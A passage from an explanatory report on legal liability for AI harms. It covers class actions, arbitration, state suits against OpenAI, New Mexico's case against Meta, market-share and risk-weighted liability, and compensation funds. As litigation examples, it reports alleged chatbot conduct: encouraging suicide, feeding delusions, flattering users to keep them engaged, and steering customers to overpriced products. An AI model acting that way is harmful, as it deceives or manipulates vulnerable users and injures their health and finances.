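A victim who could prove causation may still have no reason to sue, because suing would cost more than they could win. Suppose a shopping assistant steers customers towards overpriced products, and each customer loses $200. A customer who sued to recover that $200 would have to pay experts $500,000 to show how the assistant chose the products.

The calculation changes if one lawsuit covers all the customers. If the lawyers receive 30 percent of any award and have an even chance of winning, they can expect $30 for each customer in the case. They would cover the experts' fees with about 16,700 customers and could expect $3 million with 100,000. Larger claims can have the same problem. A rejected job applicant who lost $50,000 in wages can't sue alone if analysing the screening software costs $200,000.

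Many companies' terms of service block joint lawsuits. An **arbitration clause** sends disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court, and most such clauses also forbid customers to combine their claims. The US Supreme Court enforces these clauses even when a claim would cost more to pursue alone than it could recover. In *American Express v. Italian Colors* (2013), the court held a group of small merchants to such a clause, even though the expert analysis they needed would cost at least several hundred thousand dollars and no merchant could recover more than $38,549.

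These clauses generally don't bind people who never agreed to them, such as someone whose photograph a stranger gave to an image generator. They don't bind state attorneys general, and people under 18 can usually cancel their contracts. Customers who are bound can still file thousands of separate arbitration claims at once. If a company has to pay $2,000 in fees for each claim and 5,000 people file, it owes $10 million before any hearing. Some companies have responded by rewriting their clauses so that arbitrators handle such claims in batches.

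### Five routes and what each must prove

In a **class action**, one or a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. In a US federal court, the representatives must show that the class is too large for separate suits to be practical, that their own claims are typical, and that at least one question has the same answer for everybody. To win damages, they must also show that the shared questions outweigh the individual ones. The result binds every member who hasn't opted out.

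When injuries are serious and very different, people usually file their own suits and the courts coordinate them. In federal **multidistrict litigation**, a panel of judges sends cases that share a factual question to one judge, who supervises the exchange of evidence and makes the early rulings. Cases still unresolved after this stage return to their original courts for trial. California's state courts have a similar procedure, the Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding, in which the chosen judge can also hold the trials. Coordination avoids repeating the same document searches, but each claimant must still prove specific causation. Courts often try a few "bellwether" cases first to help both sides estimate what the others are worth.

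A state attorney general can sue under consumer protection law. The state typically has to prove that the company deceived people or treated them unfairly, and how often it did so, but not that it injured any particular person.

States can also sue for **public nuisance**, an unreasonable interference with a right that the whole public shares, such as the right to clean air. The usual remedy is abatement, which means stopping the nuisance and repairing its effects. Courts disagree about how far nuisance law extends beyond pollution and blocked roads. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, holding that nuisance law didn't cover the marketing and sale of a lawful product.

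In the European Union, a 2020 directive lets approved consumer organisations and public bodies bring **representative actions** when a company breaks certain EU laws, including the AI Act. An organisation that only wants to stop a practice doesn't have to prove that any consumer lost anything or that the company was careless, which suits diffuse harms. Compensation is harder to get because the organisation must prove whatever national law requires, and some countries include only consumers who opt in. The directive covers consumers, so rejected job applicants would probably need another route.

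### What AI changes about joining claims

American legal scholars have recently argued that AI can make claims either more or less alike. Claims become more alike when one algorithm replaces many human decision-makers. Tenants who sued over RealPage, a program that recommends rents, could point to one piece of software instead of separate decisions by thousands of landlords. But AI can also make claims less alike by personalizing what used to be uniform. A bank's leaflet describes an investment in the same words to everyone, while its chatbot may describe it differently to each customer.

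On this argument, lawmakers can make claims easier to join by making the developer liable, because its design decisions affect everyone, while each user's behaviour differs. Copyright litigation supports this. Authors trying to show that a chatbot's replies copied their books would have to compare particular replies with particular passages. The authors who sued Anthropic in 2024 won class status on the simpler claim that the company had downloaded their books from pirate libraries. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book.

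Lawmakers can also ban a tool outright, so that claimants don't have to show how it affected them. In Massachusetts, a job applicant sued the pharmacy chain CVS for using software to assess video interviews, allegedly for honesty among other things. He argued that this broke a state ban on lie detector tests for job applicants. If he was right, every applicant who took the test had a claim, whatever the software concluded about them.

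The scholarship also identifies harms that claimants can prove only as a group. Suppose a bank's chatbot recommends an expensive fund to 4,000 customers, when a fair chatbot would have recommended it to 3,000. The chatbot's answers vary by chance, so replaying the conversations wouldn't reveal which 1,000 customers it misled. If those 1,000 customers each lost $400, the bank caused $400,000 of harm. Under the proportional recovery described in the discussion of causation, a court could award each of the 4,000 customers $100.

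In other cases, there may be a wrong only when the uses are taken together. Removing one obscure novel from a model's training data would not affect the developer's profits, but removing every obscure novel might ruin the product. No single author could claim a share of the profits, even though the authors together contributed to them. American law doesn't generally recognise a claim that belongs to a group when none of its members has one, so legislators would probably have to create it.

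### Three Supreme Court cases

*Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011) supports the first part of the argument. About 1.5 million women accused Wal-Mart of discrimination in pay and promotion. The Supreme Court refused to let them sue as a class because local managers had made the decisions at their own discretion, and nothing connected the managers' reasons. If Wal-Mart had used one program to choose whom to promote, the women could all have raised the same question about it.

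The same ruling weakens the case of the bank's customers. A lower court had planned to try a sample of the women's claims and use the results to calculate what Wal-Mart owed the rest. The Supreme Court called this "Trial by Formula" and rejected it because Wal-Mart was entitled to defend each employment decision separately. The bank could make the same objection to paying everyone $100.

*Tyson Foods v. Bouaphakeo* (2016) allowed some use of statistical evidence. More than 3,000 workers at a pork plant in Iowa wanted overtime pay for the minutes they spent putting on and taking off protective gear. Tyson had not recorded the time, so an expert filmed a sample of workers and calculated averages of 18 and 21 minutes a day for two groups of jobs. The Supreme Court accepted this evidence because each worker could have relied on the same sample in an individual suit.

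The test transfers quite well to software that treats everyone by the same rules. An expert could take a sample of job applications, change only the details that suggest age, such as graduation year, and measure how the scores move. Any applicant suing alone could use that result. The test transfers badly to chatbots, because average figures for thousands of conversations are weak evidence of whether a particular conversation harmed the person who had it.

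*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) poses the greatest difficulty for the argument. TransUnion, a credit-reporting company, used one crude matching process that made the same kind of error about thousands of people. It compared customers' first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked 8,185 class members as possible matches. During the relevant period, it sent the misleading reports of only 1,853 of them to other businesses. The Supreme Court held that the other 6,332 had suffered no concrete harm from the false label, so they could not recover damages for it in federal court.

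Claimants need both a shared algorithm and records showing what happened to each person after the algorithm made its mistake. Lawyers have a reason to prefer state courts, which set their own rules on this point.

### One screening tool and many conversations

*Mobley v. Workday* is close to ideal for joining claims because Derek Mobley alleges that one system disadvantaged older applicants at many employers. In July 2024 the judge let him proceed on the theory that Workday had acted as the employers' agent by screening applicants for them. The decision meant that Workday itself could be liable, so applicants could bring one case against it instead of a separate case against each employer.

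The age claim is a **collective action**, which is like a class action but covers only people who opt in. Its standard for joining is easier to meet, but it reaches far fewer people. About 15,000 people have joined, a tiny share of those who submitted the 1.1 billion rejected applications.

No court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday wants the judge to break up the collective after the March hearing. If that happens, the members could still sue separately, but each would need their own expert analysis, which few could afford.

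Workday objects that nothing shows its AI features scored most of these applicants. This resembles the problem in *TransUnion*, because an applicant whose score no employer used is in much the same position as someone whose false alert never left the company's files. The objection is a reason to find out which applicants the software scored and what employers did with the scores, but all the applicants still share the question of whether the software favours younger people.

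The injury suits over ChatGPT are different. Tech Justice Law announced three in October 2026. In one, the family of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old with no history of mental illness, alleges that three months of philosophical conversations persuaded him that life was suffering, and that he then died by suicide. In the other two, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works allege that ChatGPT drove them into psychosis, from which they are recovering. Hill wanted to communicate with a loved one who had died, and Works wanted a reliable source of information.

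*Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) lists a fourth new suit, by James Gates, and about a dozen earlier ones from the same group of lawyers. Many of the earlier suits are already part of a California coordination proceeding in San Francisco, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (No. 5431), and the lawyers expect the new ones to join it. *8 States sue OpenAI for child safety concerns* (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, 2026) counts around 80 injury and state suits against OpenAI. That count is unofficial and may be slightly high, since the complaint linked for Pennsylvania concerns Character.AI.

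Coordination suits these cases better than a class action would. The claimants share questions about how OpenAI designed and tested GPT-4o, and one judge can oversee discovery on those questions. But Hill's conversations don't show what ChatGPT said to Habib, so lawyers need each person's chat logs. OpenAI's defences will also vary. It has argued that Adam Raine was ill before he used ChatGPT, an argument that would fail against the Habib family if their account is correct.

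A fifth private suit from the same week does seek to become a class action. A mother and her two children accuse OpenAI of wrongly acquiring children's data. Their claim depends much less on what ChatGPT said to each child, because the alleged wrong is how OpenAI gathered the data. The difference between the two kinds of suit is good evidence that claims about a company's own conduct are easier to join than claims about a model's replies.

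### Eight states against OpenAI

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI, each in their own state's courts. Bernard and Hendrix report that the states share outside lawyers and that the complaints contain long identical passages. Florida had filed a similar suit in June, so nine state courts will consider many of the same claims. They may reach different conclusions, because multidistrict litigation covers only federal cases and California's procedure covers only California cases.

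The states' main allegation is that OpenAI described ChatGPT as safe when it was not. They cite the minimum ages of 12 and 13 that OpenAI gave for its app, and they say it broke a promise to devote more computing power to safety research. They also allege that the company made some models flattering and emotionally expressive to keep people talking, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Iowa has a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents.

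This approach avoids much of the difficulty with personalised replies. OpenAI's statements about safety were public, so a court can judge them without reading millions of conversations. The states still need evidence that the product was dangerous, and they use examples of ChatGPT encouraging suicide, feeding delusions and giving harmful medical advice. A modest number of examples could show that a general promise of safety was misleading, but not how many people were harmed.

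The states want civil penalties, damages and court orders changing how ChatGPT works, according to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026). Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless the developer can show that the models share human values. That demand has little to do with misleading parents about an app, and a court may well find it too remote from the alleged violations.

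OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had introduced parental controls, break reminders, and age-appropriate protections. He said it would keep working with experts on safeguards and with the states on industry-wide rules. His reply doesn't answer the accusation about past statements, because safeguards OpenAI added later can't make an earlier claim of safety true, though they might reduce the need for a court order.

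### How New Mexico proved its case against Meta

The states are following a plan that worked against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. New Mexico sued the company in December 2023, and the case had two phases. The state's First Judicial District Court set out the evidence from both in its *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026).

In the first phase, a jury considered whether Meta had misled people about the risks of its platforms. The judge told the jurors to count the people under 18 in New Mexico who had used a platform because they weren't properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. In March 2026 the jury settled on 75,000 violations, without anyone having to identify the individual users. It imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each violation, or $375 million. For comparison, Instagram had an average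 of about 180,000 monthly users aged 13 to 17 in the state between 2018 and 2024.

The second phase concerned public nuisance, and the judge decided it himself. One of the state's experts, Zachary Ward, analysed a 2023 survey of New Mexico's students, adjusting for other influences the survey recorded. He estimated that 21 percent of children aged 11 to 17 with a mental health concern would not have had it without social media. That is one in ten of all children that age.

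A child who sued with only this figure would lose, because an individual claimant must show a probability above 50 percent, and 21 percent is far below that. The state had to show that Meta was a substantial cause of a problem affecting the public, and it pointed to overcrowded hospitals, disrupted schools and overworked police. It didn't need to say which children social media had harmed.

Meta's experts testified that studies don't definitively establish that social media causes mental illness. They had a point about the survey, since a survey taken at one time can't easily show whether social media makes teenagers unhappy or unhappy teenagers use it more. But the state also had studies that followed teenagers over time, experiments in which people cut back and felt less depressed, and testimony from a psychiatrist who treated children in New Mexico. The judge considered the evidence as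 a whole and found Meta's experts too restrictive. This approach is sensible in a civil case, which doesn't require scientific certainty.

There was less statistical support for attributing the harm to Meta in particular than to social media in general. Ward's 21 percent covers every platform, and other evidence showed that 73 percent of American teenagers used YouTube daily, 57 percent used TikTok and 50 percent used Instagram. To connect the harm to Meta, the judge relied on school staff, who said Instagram caused them the most trouble, and on the company's own documents. In a 2019 internal analysis, 26 percent of the accounts that Instagram recommended to suspected groomers belonged to teenagers. The judge reduced Meta's payment to allow for the other companies' contributions to the harm, a problem covered in the next section.

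The judge also distinguished between Meta's products. He held that WhatsApp had not contributed to the nuisance, because it doesn't recommend people or content to its users. In effect, he traced the harm to recommendations, a design feature the other two products shared.

Focusing on design also let the state avoid Section 230, a federal law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. The judge held that the law didn't apply because the state was suing over Meta's features. But he declined to ban endless scrolling and autoplay, partly because a ban might interfere with how Meta presents users' posts and partly because it would put one company at a disadvantage. The second reason makes an industry-wide practice hard to fix in a case with only one defendant.

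He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for screening, treatment and prevention. He limited spending to five years, rather than the 15 proposed by the state's expert, reasoning that a longer programme would treat harms that don't yet exist. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, compares the fund to paying for an environmental clean-up, whereas the jury's penalty punishes past misconduct. Meta has said it will appeal, according to PBS.

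### What Meta has agreed or been ordered to pay

News reports give several different totals for the social media cases, because they add up different things.

| Case | Stage | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| New Mexico, deceptive practices | Jury verdict, March 2026 | $375 million |
| New Mexico, public nuisance | Judge's order, August 2026 | $567 million |
| 47 states, Washington, D.C., and three territories | Proposed settlement, August 2026 | $12.2 billion to $17.1 billion |
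| Texas | Separate settlement, August 2026 | More than $1 billion |
| Breathitt County schools, Kentucky | Settlement, May 2026 | Undisclosed |

The two New Mexico payments total $942 million, the figure given in *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026), a briefing on the case. They are separate from the large settlement, which New Mexico, Texas and Florida did not join.

The range for that settlement comes from the Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison secures sweeping measures from Meta to protect children* (2026). The final figure depends on whether TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube accept similar terms. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) adds that Meta would pay over ten years and that the deal needs a federal court's approval.

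Another widely reported figure, $16.7 billion, seems to leave out part of the deal. In *Meta settles 29-state youth case for up to $16.68bn*, Stanciuc (2026) took the maximum from court papers. The Daily Beast's *Zuckerberg’s Meta Agrees to Pay $17B in Bombshell Child Safety Case* reports a further $459.3 million for older privacy claims over Cambridge Analytica, a firm that obtained Facebook users' data. The total is about $17.1 billion, which probably explains the difference. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) explains that reports of $18 billion include Texas.

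The settlement came eight days after the trial began, so no judge or jury decided whether the states' claims were true. Four of the states had originally sought $200 billion, according to The Daily Beast. The settlement was for less than a tenth of that, which could mean the states doubted their evidence, or wanted changes within months rather than after years of appeals. Meta agreed to an independent auditor and, for users under 18, a default limit of two hours a day and a block on use between midnight and 6 a.m. Parents can lift both restrictions.

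Private claimants have gained less. Breathitt County's school district was the first federal bellwether among about 1,200 similar cases. It had asked for more than $60 million, but Fortune (2026) reports that Meta and the other defendants settled the month before the trial. The remaining districts therefore have no verdict from the case to use as a guide. The next federal trial of this kind, for a district in Tucson, is due in January 2027, according to the Tech Oversight Project (2026). EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026) notes that thousands of suits by individuals and school districts continue.

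### How much of this applies to chatbots

All eight states that sued OpenAI in October are also parties to the Meta settlement. Part of their case should be easier than the one against Meta, because ChatGPT writes its own replies, while Instagram mostly displays what its users post. OpenAI would therefore have more trouble using Section 230 as a defence.

The New Mexico judge also ruled on the chatbots Meta offers on its platforms. Meta had expressed surprise that people used them in ways it hadn't intended, but the judge found it "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected" that teenagers and others would misuse them. He ordered Meta to prevent users under 18 in New Mexico from having romantic or sexual exchanges with the chatbots. The ruling doesn't bind courts in other states, but they may find its reasoning persuasive if OpenAI argues that it could not have anticipated what users would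 do.

Proving harm across a population will be harder. New Mexico had more than a decade of survey data, and its survey asked students how often they used social media. To make a similar case against OpenAI, a state would need to ask about chatbots, preferably naming each product, so that it could compare ChatGPT's users with people who use a rival or no chatbot. A state that starts asking now would have several years of answers by the time a nuisance claim came to trial. Until then, the claims about misleading statements are stronger, because they require much less proof of what ChatGPT did to its users.

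## Dividing responsibility among several models and companies

The New Mexico judge reduced Meta's payment because other companies had contributed to the same harm. Courts will face similar questions about AI when several companies behind one model contribute to the same injury, or when each injury comes from a single model but nobody can tell which model.

### Several companies behind one injury

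Suppose a therapy app's dangerous advice injures users, and a court values their injuries at $10 million. The court finds the developer of the app's underlying model 30 percent at fault, the firm that fine-tuned the model 50 percent, and the app's owner 20 percent.

Under **several liability**, each company owes only its own share: $3 million for the developer, $5 million for the fine-tuning firm and $2 million for the app's owner. If the fine-tuning firm is bankrupt, the victims lose $5 million. Under **joint and several liability**, the victims can collect the whole $10 million from any one of the companies, which can then ask the others to contribute. The solvent companies therefore cover the bankrupt firm's share. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) explains that American law usually divides a missing share in proportion to the others' fault, so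 the developer would pay $6 million in total and the app's owner $4 million.

Joint and several liability can be harsh because a company that is 1 percent at fault may have to pay all the damages. Some American states therefore apply it only to defendants whose share of the fault is above a threshold, often 50 or 51 percent. With a 51 percent threshold, each of the three companies would owe at most its own share.

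The EU's new product liability rules allow joint and several liability when two or more companies are liable for the same damage. In discrimination claims, Colorado's 2026 law on automated decisions instead divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault.

### When nobody knows which model did it

In November 1945, two quail hunters in California carelessly fired towards a third, Charles Summers, and a pellet hit him in the eye. It came from one of the two guns, but nobody could tell which, so Summers couldn't show that either man was more likely than not to have injured him. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), the Supreme Court of California required each hunter to prove that he hadn't caused the injury. Neither could, so both were liable for all of it. The court reasoned that otherwise two careless people would escape liability and the victim would get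 nothing. This rule is called **alternative liability**.

The rule could apply to the earlier fraud example if the criminal had used three models and the victim could get past the usual bar on claims for purely economic loss. She would have to show that all three developers were careless and that one of their models wrote the message. If the criminal might also have used a fourth model whose developer wasn't in court, the rule wouldn't apply.

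Judith Sindell blamed a tumour and precancerous growths on DES, a drug her mother had taken during pregnancy, but she couldn't identify which company had made the pills. About 200 companies had made DES, and only five were involved in the appeal, so the manufacturer might not have been among them. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California created **market-share liability** for such cases. The victim must sue the makers of a substantial share of the drug that her mother might have taken. Each company then pays damages in proportion to its market share unless it proves that it couldn't have made the pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it started making DES after Sindell was born.

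The dissenting judges objected that a company might have to pay even though it very probably had nothing to do with the plaintiff's injury. This objection is serious for a single verdict, but less so when many victims sue. If 1,000 women have equal claims, a company with 20 percent of the market pays a fifth of each claim instead of paying 200 claims in full, and the total is the same.

That result depends on the products being interchangeable. Every company made DES to the same formula, so each pill carried the same risk and a company's share of sales approximated its share of the harm. The California Court of Appeal (2003) contrasted DES with asbestos products, whose risks vary. The same court's decision in *Richie v. Bridgestone/Firestone, Inc* (1994) notes that the court had accepted the theory for asbestos brake pads, a much narrower group of products.

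A New York court refused to extend market-share liability to lead paint. According to LexPlug's case summary, *Brenner v. American Cyanamid Co*, paints contained different amounts of lead, and companies had entered and left the market over 29 years. Paint makers and property owners also controlled some of the risk, and lead poisoning has no "signature" injury that points to paint. An AI developer could make almost the same arguments, because models differ, their versions change every few months, deployers add their own safeguards, and a mental health crisis can have many causes.

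Lior (2024), in *Holding AI Accountable*, nevertheless thinks market-share liability suits AI because a few large companies dominate the industry, their models work in similar ways, and some harms may take years to appear. She adds that the rule would encourage companies to document and track their products. Concentration does make it easier to sue companies that together hold most of the market. Similar technology is a weaker argument, because it doesn't guarantee similar risk. Even the two Llama versions compared earlier, which shared a base model, behaved very differently.

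### Weighting shares by risk

If products carry different risks, a court could adjust for them. Rostron (2004), in *Beyond Market Share Liability*, develops a theory of proportional liability for products that aren't interchangeable. The basic calculation is:

company's share = (its use × its rate of harm) / (the sum of use × rate of harm for all companies)

Suppose people use three models a combined 100 million times, and the models cause 160 injuries that cost $625,000 each, or $100 million in total. Nobody can tell which model caused which injury, but tests show that models A and B each cause one injury per million uses and model C causes four.

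| Model | Share of use | Expected injuries | Pays by market share | Pays by risk-weighted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 50 | $50 million | $31.25 million (31%) |
| B | 30% | 30 | $30 million | $18.75 million (19%) |
| C | 20% | 80 | $20 million | $50 million (50%) |

Under ordinary market-share liability, C's developer would pay $30 million less than the harm its model caused, and the two safer developers would pay the difference.

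The court doesn't need the exact rates, since only their ratio affects the shares. It is enough to show that C gives a dangerous reply four times as often as the others in replay tests, provided such replies are equally harmful whichever model gives them. But a poor estimate of the ratio can greatly change what a developer owes. If C's rate could be anywhere from two to six times the others', its developer could owe between $33 million and $60 million.

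The rates should also exclude injuries that would have happened anyway, which is part of proving causation. If 0.5 injuries per million uses would have occurred without any model, the models caused only 110 of the 160 injuries, and C's share of those 110 is 64 percent.

Risk weighting is more accurate than market share, but it makes victims' compensation depend more on the most dangerous company staying solvent. If that company, C's developer, goes bankrupt and the others owe only their own shares, the victims collect $80 million under market share but $50 million under risk weighting.

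| Method | What one company can owe | Data the court needs |
|---|---|---|
| Joint and several | The entire harm | Proof that each company contributed to the same injury |
| Several | Its share of fault | A percentage of fault for each party |
| Alternative | The entire harm | Proof that every defendant was careless and that one of them did it |
| Market share | Its share of use | Each model's use in the relevant place and period, and evidence of equal risk |
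| Risk-weighted | Its share of expected injuries | The same usage figures, and each model's relative rate of harm |

### Developer, deployer or user

The economic argument for making developers pay for harm is that they can usually prevent it most cheaply. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, points out that developers control the design, the training data and the safety measures, while users have little control or technical knowledge. A developer's fix can also reach every product built on the model.

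Developers can't see everything their customers do. A model that summarises contracts safely may be dangerous as a companion for teenagers. The deployer chooses the task, the audience and many of the safeguards, and it has less reason to choose well if it never has to pay for the harm that results.

Users who deliberately defeat safeguards may deserve most of the blame, but they are often hard to find or unable to pay damages. In cases about suicide or delusions, the user is usually the victim.

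The Future of Life Institute's ARCH Act, the model bill that counts deaths over twelve months, puts liability for catastrophic harm almost entirely on developers. Developers in the "chain of development" are jointly and severally liable, regardless of fault. The chain includes frontier developers that trained the base model, substantially fine-tuned it or released its weights. A developer that pays can recover money from the others according to how much each contributed to causing the harm. The Act exempts independent deployers and users, although other laws still apply to them. It also exempts small firms that fine-tune a model, because a company only counts as a frontier developer if it has carried out a training run of more than 10²⁶ operations.

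If the therapy app had caused a catastrophe, the model's developer would owe all the damages under this bill, even though it bore only 30 percent of the fault. The bill would give it no right to recover any of that money from the other two companies, unless one of them was also a frontier developer.

The *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a second model bill from the Future of Life Institute, spreads liability more widely. Developers, distributors and deployers of a defective frontier model are jointly and severally liable if their conduct was a proximate cause of the harm. The court divides liability among them by considering each company's causal role, its part in creating the defect, what it could know about the risks and how close its actions were to the harm. Both bills cancel contracts that make other companies cover the developer's liability.

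The second approach seems better for most diffuse harms because victims can still collect from the richest company and deployers still have a reason to be careful. The ARCH Act is simpler, which may matter more after a disaster that would bankrupt most deployers anyway.

Neither bill sets percentages. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* proposes that each party's share should depend on how much its intentions shaped the harmful output. It compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. The developer chooses the die but not how each roll lands, so it is responsible for the risks of the design. The deployer is responsible for the setting and the user for the instructions. This is a sensible way to organise the evidence, but it doesn't convert each party's intentions into a percentage.

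The paper suggests borrowing from Superfund, the American law on cleaning up toxic waste, to make the division workable. It describes a system in which each contributor is liable for its share unless it proves otherwise. Superfund is often harsher than this, because courts commonly hold each polluter liable for the whole harm (joint and several liability) unless it can prove that the harm is divisible. Good records help a company under either version.

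An AI developer could argue for a smaller share of responsibility by running the replay tests described earlier without the fine-tuning or the deployer's instructions. But sometimes a weak safeguard and a careless instruction are each harmless alone and dangerous together. No test would reveal a correct way to split responsibility between the two, unlike in a pollution case, where a court can measure how much waste each company dumped.

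Lior would instead hold liable whoever was best able to monitor and direct an AI agent. This is often the developer at first and the operator once the agent is widely used. Where they share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable.

### Open weights and fine-tuned descendants

A developer that releases a model's weights can't withdraw them or stop people from removing the safeguards. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* concludes that removing safeguards should shift liability towards whoever deploys or uses the altered model. It adds that adequate warnings could also shift responsibility towards deployers and users without discouraging open models.

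The Future of Life Institute takes nearly the opposite view. Under the ARCH Act, a frontier developer that releases weights is liable for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from any copy or descendant for five years. Under the product liability bill, a developer can avoid liability by proving that someone else substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. Routine fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change the developer should have known the release would make possible. Since people often strip safeguards from open models, this defense would rarely help developers.

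The disagreement is partly about how a developer should handle a risk it can foresee but can't control after release. Liability gives the developer a reason to test how easily others can remove a model's safeguards before releasing it. It could also discourage developers from releasing models that many people would find useful but a few might misuse. Limiting liability to a fixed period reduces that burden, though five years is a long time when a model may be obsolete after one.

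Fine-tuned models also complicate risk-weighted shares. Suppose model C in the earlier example is a fine-tuned version of model A. C causes four injuries per million uses, and A causes one. If the two have similar users, a reasonable starting point is to charge A's developer for one of the four injuries and the fine-tuning firm for the other three. Of C's $50 million share, A's developer would then pay $12.5 million and the firm would pay $37.5 million. A's developer would pay too little under this split if the fine-tuning merely exposed a fault that the developer had known about and left in place.

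Usage is also hard to measure, because nobody counts how often people run a downloaded model. Suppose an open-weight model accounts for 20 percent of all use, and three companies' models account for 40, 24 and 16 percent. A court that overlooked the open-weight model would calculate the companies' shares as 50, 30 and 20 percent. If all four models were equally risky, the companies would also be paying for the fifth of the harm that the open-weight model caused.

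### How mock jurors divided the blame

In American courts, juries often decide each party's percentage of fault, and the victim's own share can matter most because it can rule out compensation. Haykel reports that in four states and Washington, D.C., a victim who is even 1 percent at fault receives nothing. Another 33 states deny compensation to victims whose share reaches 50 or 51 percent, depending on the state. He worries that developers will escape liability by arguing that users were at least half to blame.

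Nguyen and colleagues asked 199 Americans, recruited online, to divide fault for harms involving AI. Each participant read two of four stories, which covered a cloned voice in a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and deleted business data. They divided fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the user and the AI system itself. They then learned that an AI system can't legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.

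Of the 190 participants who passed attention checks, 69 (36 percent) blamed the AI in at least one story. Those who blamed it often didn't transfer its share to the company. One participant initially gave the victim 10 percent of the blame, the company 40, the user 35 and the AI 15. In the second round, the same person gave the victim 25 percent, the company 30 and the user 45. Deducting the victim's share from a $100,000 loss would then leave $75,000 instead of $90,000.

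Nguyen and colleagues call this "blame leakage" and measure it against two assumptions. If the company should absorb all of the AI's share, as employers do for their employees, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of 97 answers (73 percent). If everyone's share should grow in proportion, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27 percent). The lower figure is better evidence that removing the AI changes how people judge the others, because the higher one also counts people who kept the others' relative shares the same.

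In the final round, the researchers explained a legal rule to each participant and showed how the percentages would affect the money. Some participants got a rule with a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability. The concern was that jurors might invent some fault for a company just to make sure the victim got paid.

Only 10 of 258 answers crossed a threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that learned only about rules without a threshold. Across all the threshold rules, findings that favoured the victim rose by 3.9 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 0.3 to 7.6). One participant raised the company's fault from 10 percent to 51 percent, exactly the threshold, after assuming that the company had given an assurance the story never mentioned.

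Nguyen and colleagues therefore recommend joint and several liability for companies and people who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. That would help when blame shifts to a user who can't pay, but not when it shifts only to the victim, as it did in 23 of the 97 answers. The participants also worked from one-paragraph stories, without lawyers or other jurors to challenge them. The experiment treated the developer and deployer as one company, on the reasoning that contracts can divide the cost between them, but the Future of Life Institute wants to restrict those contracts.

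### Paying victims without naming a model

A compensation fund avoids disputes over how to divide responsibility by paying anyone with a qualifying injury. The American vaccine fund, funded by a tax on each dose, has paid more than $4 billion since the 1980s. Haykel argues that an AI fund could compensate people faster than lawsuits do and give companies more predictable costs. It would need a schedule of payments for different harms and good data on how often they occur, which is currently lacking.

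A fund doesn't have to identify the model, but it still has to decide which injuries to cover. In the earlier chatbot example, a fund that paid all 1,500 users who had crises would pay for three times the harm the chatbot caused.

Funds also lose much of the deterrence that liability provides. Suppose a fund covers the $100 million of harm from models A, B and C by charging their developers $1 per use, and C's developer pays $20 million. Making C as safe as the others would reduce the number of injuries from 160 to 100 and the harm by $37.5 million. The levy would drop to 62.5 cents per use, so C's developer would pay $12.5 million. Because it would save only $7.5 million, it won't make a repair that costs $10 million. Under risk-weighted liability, it would save the full $37.5 million.

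Safer companies can complain that they pay for more harm than they cause. A's developer pays $50 million into the fund for $31.25 million of harm, so it would leave if membership were voluntary. The remaining members would then have a higher average risk and pay a higher levy.

Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, examines government-backed funds. America's 1957 nuclear law made reactor operators strictly liable and required them to buy private insurance, and the government covered damage beyond what that insurance paid. Tran doubts that the public should do the same for AI, since companies would keep the profits while taxpayers shared the losses. Governments have a better reason to contribute when they deploy the AI themselves or help develop it.

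Haykel suggests following the example of America's oil spill fund to preserve some deterrence. The fund can pay victims when the responsible company can't or won't, and then try to recover the money from it. An AI fund could do the same whenever investigators identified the model responsible, and use risk-weighted levies to pay for the remaining cases.

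## Slow effects on society

Even a compensation fund can pay only claimants with recognisable injuries, and some suspected effects of AI cause few such injuries. If people gradually come to depend on chatbots for personal decisions, or employers stop hiring graduates for routine office work, nobody can say which day the harm happened. These effects are the **standing conditions** mentioned earlier, which rules about single incidents tend to miss.

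### Why rules about incidents don't work

Suppose a chatbot has 100 million weekly users, and 70,000 of them show signs of psychosis each week. If the law requires a report whenever AI may have contributed to a serious illness, the company will have to report every week, and regulators will soon learn nothing new from the reports. But the company may never have to report if the law covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* when they applied their own criteria to psychological harm from chatbots. The harm was continuous and worldwide, so it always met their criterion for cross-border spread.

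They suggest watching for an abnormal change in the harm's rate, severity or distribution. Banks already treat fraud this way, expecting some losses every month and escalating when the losses exceed a set tolerance. The Bank of England has a related rule for breakdowns. Since some disruption will happen, financial firms must set **impact tolerances** in advance, the points at which disruption to a service becomes intolerable. A bank might decide, for example, that its customers can go without card payments for four hours at most.

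For AI, the approach that Gomez and colleagues propose involves four tasks:

1. Agree on categories, so that every company counts the same thing.
2. Measure the harm continuously for long enough to establish a baseline.
3. Set a tolerance.
4. Investigate when the measurements exceed it.

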